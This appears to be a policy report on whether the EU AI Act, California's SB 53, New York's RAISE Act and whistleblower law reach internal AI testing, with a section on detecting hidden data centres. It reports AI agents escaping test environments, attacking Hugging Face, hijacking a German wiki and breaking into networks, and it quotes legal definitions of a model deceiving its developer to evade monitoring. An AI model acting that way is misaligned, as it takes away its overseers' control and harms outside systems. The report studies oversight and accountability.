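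The Commission has a stronger argument about models that go on sale. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout development, so the AI Office can ask what happened in earlier tests. This could bring Anthropic's incidents within the Act, if the Claude models involved were on sale in Europe. The argument doesn't apply to a prototype that stays inside the company. If the courts accept the narrower reading, a developer could have fewer duties for a model it considers too dangerous to sell than for its ordinary products.

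Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves a controlled environment. This is persuasive as policy, since the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but the legal position is less certain. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and it has not yet had a case on it.

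### The Commission's response

By early September 2026 the AI Office had sent more than 30 AI companies information requests about how they secure their models, whether they allow outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had received no request because they were already in close dialogue with her officials, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

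Two other incidents showed how much the AI Office depends on companies to report. In May, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. That position is hard to reconcile with the view that testing is wholly exempt. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages, many to each other. OpenAI did report this incident, but a Commission spokesperson would not disclose when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*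 notes that the wiki takeover is not clearly either.

The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss models escaping their developers' control. That month it also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks, seeking more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

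On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

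A formal investigation might take years to produce a penalty. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, within months of the main duties taking effect, but it imposed no fines in the first year and fined X two years after opening the case. Under the AI Act, the Commission can act faster by accepting a company's promises to reduce a systemic risk and making them binding. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to change how they test models without conceding that the Act covers the tests.

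### What SB 53 requires

California's law directly addresses internal use. AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later training by the same developer. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

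A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries can reach officials long before a model goes on sale, and they are probably the most useful part of the law for detecting secret work. But the law lets the developer assess the risk itself and submit only a summary. It also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so journalists cannot check whether a developer has sent any.

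The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

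All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury
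- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

OpenAI's agents did not kill or injure anyone, and the known damage to Hugging Face is far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground is deception, but a prosecutor would have to show that the agents meant to evade OpenAI's controls and had made a catastrophe materially more likely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right about incident reports, but OpenAI's confidential summaries may still have had to cover the danger of losing control.

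Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but face no penalty under the law if they don't. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum European penalty would be €600 million.

A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as high. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own rules has an incentive to keep them vague, although SB 53 requires it to publish them and explain any material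 change within 30 days.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers of the most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline will help only if the incident meets the law's definition, and the law does not cover small laboratories.

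Federal law could override both states. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If Congress adopted the House draft without equivalent reporting duties, the Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving the confidential summaries. The Senate draft might give officials more power than California has now. Neither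 draft had become law by early December 2026.

### Five organisations under both laws

In the table, the defence ministry belongs to an EU country and uses AI only for military purposes. The small laboratory stays below both compute thresholds, and the large one exceeds both and plans to sell some of its models in Europe.

| Organisation | Duty under the AI Act | Duty under SB 53 | Who receives a report | What stays unseen |
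| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence ministry | None | None, unless it trains a frontier model itself | Nobody under these laws | The system, its tests and its errors |
| Small private laboratory | None before release | None | Nobody | All its internal work |
| Large laboratory testing an unreleased model | Notice of a model bound for the European market; duties to assess risks and report incidents are disputed if it never goes on sale | Summaries of internal risk, and reports of critical incidents | The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services | Most test results, and incidents outside the definitions |
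| Foreign company with no customers in the EU or California | Usually none, unless it uses the system or its output in the EU | Unclear, even if it trains a frontier model | Probably nobody | Nearly everything |
| Criminal group | Usually none before release or use | None below the compute threshold | Nobody, since the group will not report itself | Everything until someone finds the group or its victims |

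SB 53 does not limit its definition of a developer to companies in California. But a Californian court would need some connection to the state before it could penalise a foreign company, so a company with no staff, assets or customers there might safely ignore the law. The EU has a similar problem. Most foreign developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU must appoint a representative there whom officials can contact, but a company that sells nothing in the EU does not need one.

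The gap matters less for the criminal group than for the small laboratory. Breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, and a duty to file reports would at most give prosecutors an extra charge after an arrest. Many small laboratories, however, would comply with a reporting rule if one existed.

Of the organisations in the table, only the large laboratory is likely to submit a report under either law before release. Even then, both offices start from what the developer tells them. The AI Office can demand more, but it needs a reason to ask about a particular test. In 2026 it had reasons largely because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents or outsiders had noticed them.

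### The case for the exclusions

The military exclusion has the firmest legal basis. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Union had little room to regulate it. *Recital 24*, the official explanation as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also cites the special character of defence policy and the role of international law. A practical reason for the exclusion is that a ministry reporting weapons tests to Brussels would have to trust a civilian office with secrets it may not share even with its allies.

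Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion may go further than EU case law allows. The Court of Justice has held that EU rules can apply when a government pursues national security by imposing obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Yet the AI Act exempts security work by private companies too. Vogiatzoglou also notes that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, which the Act covers. A future judgment could therefore narrow the exclusion. Even if the exclusion survives, it prevents only oversight under the AI Act, so national parliaments can still require ministries to report AI tests to people with clearances, as American law does for secret programmes.

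Supporters of the research exclusions can argue that developers need to test dangerous abilities before release and may test less if every experiment creates paperwork and legal risk. University researchers would find the paperwork especially hard to manage. These are good reasons to leave ordinary experiments alone. But Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate scientific research lightly because controlled conditions contain the harm, and this reason no longer holds once an agent has escaped. Lagodinsky argues that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, which can happen before public release.

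A narrower rule could require developers to report any test that affects a computer system outside their control, whatever the model's size or commercial status. It would add no burden for laboratories whose experiments stay contained, beyond the monitoring they ought to do anyway. The rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the three break-ins by Claude, but it would not reveal the security company's model, because that model never left the mock hospital.

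Exempting small firms spares them the cost of complying, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A compute threshold also lets a company work out in advance whether the law applies to it. But the legislators acknowledged that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Those risks may be close, since small models already guide weapons in Ukraine and nerve agents can be designed on a ten-year-old computer. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

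Legislators could instead base the duty on what a model can do, for example by requiring companies to report any model that breaks into a realistic network unaided. That rule would cover the security company. But a company discovers such an ability only by testing for it, so firms that wanted to avoid reporting would have a reason not to test.

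## Insiders who report: Biopreparat and the AI laboratories

Some staff know what their organisation is doing even if it files no reports. Biopreparat, a network of Soviet institutes that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front, is the best-known secret weapons programme exposed by an insider. Western governments had suspected for about a decade that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty banning such weapons, but they understood little about the network until one of its directors defected in 1989. An employee of an AI company can report concerns at much less personal risk, but the company may not have broken any rule.

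### What outsiders knew about Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it at once, and it took effect in 1975. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

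The Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat around 1974. Officially it developed vaccines and other medical products, and it did enough of this work to make the cover believable. Ken Alibek, its deputy head from 1988 to 1992, said it had about 30,000 people and some 40 sites. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Drawing on émigrés' reports and satellite photographs, the United States publicly questioned this account in March 1980, but it could not prove that the laboratory was responsible. Some outside experts believed the Soviet explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on the outbreak, found it plausible for years.

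Meselson changed his mind after visiting the city in the early 1990s. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which suggested that the victims had inhaled the spores. They could not safely publish this evidence until the Soviet Union collapsed.

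### What Vladimir Pasechnik added

By 1989 Western governments suspected that the Soviet army was working on biological weapons and knew of some of its sites, but they had largely missed the role of the civilian institutes. That October Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He explained what Biopreparat was for, which institutes belonged to it and how they divided the work. Satellite photographs could not show who gave the institutes their orders.

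Pasechnik's account also gave Western leaders something specific to raise with Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to visits. In January 1991 American and British experts went to four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had spent months preparing, kept them out of some areas and denied everything. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but without an admission or a weapon to prove it. Alibek, who had helped to organise the deception, moved to the United States in 1992 and became a second senior witness.

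Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that year, banned further work and admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on further visits, but these lapsed in the mid-1990s, and the Russian army never opened its main biological laboratories. Russian officials later again denied that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The treaty had created a clear duty, and the insiders had supplied detection and attribution. The last step in the accountability chain still failed, as nobody is known to have been punished for running the programme.

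### What staff at an AI developer can report

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that the law does not forbid. A whistleblower is therefore protected only if a law covers both the subject of the report and the person who receives it. The table shows the legal position in December 2026 of an employee in California whose company has trained a model above the compute threshold in SB 53, the state's AI law.

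| Who receives the report | What the employee can report with legal protection |
| --- | --- |
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Suspected breaches of the law; some safety staff can also report a catastrophic danger that is legal |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | The same |
| The EU's AI Office | Suspected breaches of the AI Act, though European protections may not save a job in California |
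| An outside evaluator such as METR | Generally nothing |
| A journalist | Generally nothing |

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to be right. A company cannot use a contract or internal policy to prevent such a report.

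A covered employee who sues over being dismissed after reporting only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their directors and officers about reports every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

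LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds that the law greatly widens what staff can report but has some serious gaps. The definition of a covered employee is unclear, and could include everyone in information security or only part of the safety team. Contractors, who often carry out safety tests, have no protection under SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists their removal among the late amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late changes narrowed who was eligible.

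The danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. As LawAI points out, an employee who expected 49 deaths would not qualify. An employee who feared a large cyberattack that a person had directed the model to carry out would not qualify either, because the law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is little for a large company, although a successful lawsuit could cost it more.

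A warning inside OpenAI shows how these rules might work in practice. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to the company on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the release schedule.

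If those employees had gone to the attorney general, they might have struggled to show that they expected a disaster on the scale the law requires. They would probably have had a better case if they believed OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, because SB 53 makes that a violation and any employee can report one. Even a protected report might have achieved little. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

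### Dangers that break no law

The engineers at the hypothetical security company have a harder problem. Their model broke into a mock hospital's network, and the company legally kept this secret. Suppose one of them thinks the model is badly guarded and tells California's attorney general. The company is too small for SB 53 to apply. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but the engineer has no breach to report, so the company could probably dismiss them for the report. New York's law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the engineer would have a better chance of protection there.

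Legislators tie whistleblower protection to illegality partly because a court can decide whether an act broke a statute more easily than whether an experiment was too dangerous. Companies also fear that an employee who has lost an argument about strategy will take company secrets to a regulator and call the disagreement a danger. But this approach assumes that the law already forbids most of the serious dangers. That assumption may be reasonable for banks, which have had detailed rules for decades, but it is much less reasonable for unreleased AI models.

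The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees across the United States who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the standard is well tested, because federal law has long used it for government employees. The bill would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to private arbitration, which keeps disputes out of the courts and the press.

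In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Neither version had become law by early December. Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but see gaps in them, including pressures on staff that a ban on retaliation would not remove.

### Confidentiality agreements

Money is one such pressure. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their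 companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. About half signed anonymously.

The signatories asked for more than any American law now gives them. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their request that companies not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". SB 53 overrides a confidentiality agreement only for reports to certain officials and people inside the company. A federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected breach of the law. An engineer with evidence of a danger that breaks no law is therefore again in a weak position.

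Former staff can speak more freely if they stick to opinions. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September warning that AI could escape human control, would testify to city lawmakers considering AI safeguards. Such a warning may influence legislation, but an official investigating a particular test needs dates, results and the names of systems, which confidentiality agreements usually cover.

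### Europe's reporting channel

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they prefer. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive, which member states apply through their own laws, has also covered these reports. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that California's protections do not cover family members, which may matter around San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI.

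The directive is also less strict about illegality, since it covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of EU rules. In some cases it protects people who go to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. Neither provision adds duties to the AI Act, which has none for purely military AI, so a report about such AI would be outside the channel's scope. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models, so a developer's staff might have to guess whether a test is covered before they report it.

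The channel could still be useful, because an employee's report could give the AI Office a reason to ask about a particular test. A researcher in San Francisco could also send a report, but European law would probably be of little help if an American employer found out and dismissed the researcher.

### Staff with security clearances

Staff who work on classified AI have fewer people they can tell. Anyone who gives a journalist secret information about national defence may be committing a crime under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. The government can also withdraw a worker's security clearance, which usually ends a career in classified work, and judges rarely question the government's reasons.

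The main lawful ways to report are through inspectors general and Congress. Under a 1998 law, a member of an intelligence agency or one of its contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can still go to the committees, but has to tell the agency first and follow its security instructions. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an analyst's complaint that a lawful targeting system is too error-prone may not qualify.

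In a special access programme, even a sympathetic member of Congress may lack permission to hear the details. State law adds little protection, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they leave whistleblowers heavily dependent on the inspector general's independence, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in 2025.

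### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited to study its agents.

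OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it was about "safety concerns or speaking out".

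According to press reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had taken part in METR's investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, so the company may have been especially worried about leaks.

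The researchers deny leaking confidential information, and each gives a different account of what led to the dismissal. Korbak says that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

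Balesni was negotiating with other companies about keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and senior people at OpenAI knew of the work. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for it to be removed. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

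Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. Neither side has published the messages OpenAI objects to, and OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three broke. The researchers' account is more detailed, but both sides have reputations to protect. The answer may also differ for each researcher, because the email and the talks with outside groups were separate matters.

The law may offer the three researchers little help even if their account is accurate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who was not aware of any law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought there probably should not be one, though he had no firm opinion on the dismissals. The House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers mostly say they were doing their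 assigned work. Whistleblower law fits that situation poorly because it protects people who report a danger or a breach, and an employee who briefs an invited evaluator may be doing neither.

Korbak and colleagues claim that the dismissals have made their former co-workers afraid to speak. This is plausible, since nobody outside OpenAI can tell what it allows staff to disclose, and many staff may not know either. The evidence so far comes mainly from the researchers, and OpenAI rejects their version of events. If they are right, cautious staff would also be less likely to tell METR and similar groups about gaps in the data those groups receive.

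The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the company could enforce clear rules more fairly, and employees would know before sending a message whether it might get them fired. The House Democrats went further and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November.

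### When insiders stay silent or are wrong

Biopreparat also shows how rarely insiders may speak out. Its staff of about 30,000 worked at most 450,000 person-years over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected. At a rate of one senior defector per 450,000 person-years, the chance that someone at the security company, which has 60 employees, would speak out in a given year is about 1 in 7,500. Even if its employees were a thousand times as likely to speak out, the first report would take seven or eight years on average.

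These figures are very rough because they depend on a single event. Soviet scientists could not travel freely, and many people at Biopreparat knew only the cover story. American technology workers change jobs often and risk far less. People in the drone industry talked to Forbes about Eric Schmidt's company within months of its founding. But a small group can choose its members for loyalty, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and a team that believes in its work may see nothing to report.

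An insider who reports usually knows only part of what happened. Pasechnik could describe his own institute much better than the army's laboratories. An OpenAI employee who saw agents reach the internet in May 2026 might not have known about the alert in June, and a report about May alone could have made the incident look like a minor fault. Officials who receive such a report have to find out the rest themselves.

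Insiders can also lie. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence around 2000 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003, although American officials had almost no direct contact with him. The laboratories did not exist, and he told The Guardian in 2011 that he had made them up to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Even a genuine witness may exaggerate. Other researchers have disputed some of Alibek's later claims about what Soviet scientists achieved, and he had by then built a career on his expertise.

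Employees of AI laboratories may have mixed motives too, such as a grievance against a manager, shares in a rival or a belief that all such work should stop, but these motives don't make their claims false. An investigator can check many claims about AI against the developer's records, such as the logs of a test on a particular day, but needs the power to demand those records before the developer deletes them.

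## Finding hidden AI data centres

Even an organisation that prevents leaks needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a place to house the hardware if it wants to train a very large AI model. Several research groups therefore propose finding undeclared AI projects by looking for their hardware. Most of these proposals are meant for a future treaty limiting AI development, which governments would be unlikely to sign unless they could check each other's compliance. No such treaty exists, but some detection methods already work. Researchers have used public records and satellite images to locate facilities that house about 15% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

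The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, explains why compute is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes without leaving a trace, but large projects need chips in bulk, and chips are physical objects. Inspectors can find and count them, and governments can also withhold them.

### The evidence a large project leaves

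Chips leave the best records because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector could therefore start counting chips at the factory. The paper uses a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 78% of which have a known owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

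The paper calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. A blog post that uses Epoch AI's data, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives almost the same totals in that unit.

Sales records are much better at showing who owns the chips than where they are. The 15% of chips in located facilities comes to about 3 million, a fifth of the number with a known owner. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, so a more thorough search would locate more chips.

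Electricity use can also help reveal a data centre. An H100-equivalent draws roughly one kilowatt, and a data centre runs day and night, whereas an office or shop uses much less power after closing time. A power company could pick out customers with high, steady demand, but these would also include smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts (MW). Power records therefore only suggest places to look, and a foreign government normally needs the power company's help to see the records.

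Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. At 10 MW this takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips need only about 2,000 square metres, roughly a quarter of a football pitch. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice on a satellite image.

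A project also needs skilled people. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands can advance the most capable AI. That is few enough for intelligence services to notice unusual hiring, or for a treaty body to interview the most important of them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

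### How the methods complement one another

Suppose sales records show that a little-known trading company has bought 12,000 H100s, and no known data centre has received them. Investigators can then look for a site with a steady power demand of about 12 MW. A power company reports three new customers of that size, and satellite images show cooling towers beside a small building at one of the three addresses. This evidence doesn't show what the chips are used for, and the owner may be running an ordinary cloud business. Finding out would require an on-site inspection or information from someone who works there.

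*How to Catch a GPU* describes a system that would keep every advanced AI chip in a facility monitored by cameras and by meters on the power supply and network. Inspectors would also rerun declared work. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors would redo the training between two copies and check that the result matches the later one. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off, since it is much easier to verify that a chip is off than to verify what a running chip is computing.

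*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study by the think tank IAPS, discusses checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to one continent is on another, but not which building it is in. The think tank suggests using delay as a first check, followed by a video inspection or a visit if something looks wrong. It also recommends searching company filings before a sale to find out who really owns the buyer.

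*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares combining detection methods to layering slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. If three independent methods each missed 40% of hidden facilities, only 6.4% would escape all three. In practice the methods are not fully independent. A small facility buys few chips, uses little power, needs modest cooling and employs few people, so a site too small for one method to detect is often too small for the others.

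A project's size matters less to human sources than to other detection methods, because one engineer can report a small project as easily as a large one. Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy, and Scher proposes also offering them financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this and offer asylum to informants and their families. Asylum might matter more than the reward to someone working on a government's secret project.

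### What each size means for detection

The price of chips also limits who can build a hidden facility. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. The table uses that price, one kilowatt of power per chip, and the earlier assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The training threshold comes from the European AI Act.

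| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cost of the chips | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Prospects for detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $4 billion | 3 days | Good; hiding it would be difficult but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $400 million | 29 days | Fairly good, but near the limit for satellites |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $40 million | 290 days | Poor from outside; depends on chip records and people |

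A data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so it needs a large grid connection. Its owner also has to buy about one in every 200 of the chips that Epoch AI has counted. A government with satellites, chip records and informants would have several chances to notice the data centre.

The evidence is thinner at 10,000. The 10 MW limit comes largely from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. These ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test gives little evidence of where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method starts to fail. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, since they have better images and more staff than a lone researcher. The paper does not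 rule out a deliberately hidden facility of this size.

At 1,000, the building usually has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A satellite could photograph it, but an analyst would have no reason to single it out.

The number of possible sites also rises quickly as the power threshold falls. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Nobody has estimated the number above 1 MW, but it must lie between the two. Fifty inspection teams, each checking one site a week, would take about six months to check 1,325 sites and more than eleven years to check 30,000.

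These thresholds will also shift as chips improve. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* projects that 27 million H100-equivalents on future hardware would need 7.4 GW, or about 0.27 kW each. At that rate, a 10 MW facility would hold about 36,000 H100-equivalents, and one with 10,000 would draw only 2.7 MW, less than the largest site the classifier missed. Even with satellite detection unchanged, a facility too small to be found could do more than three times as much computing as before.

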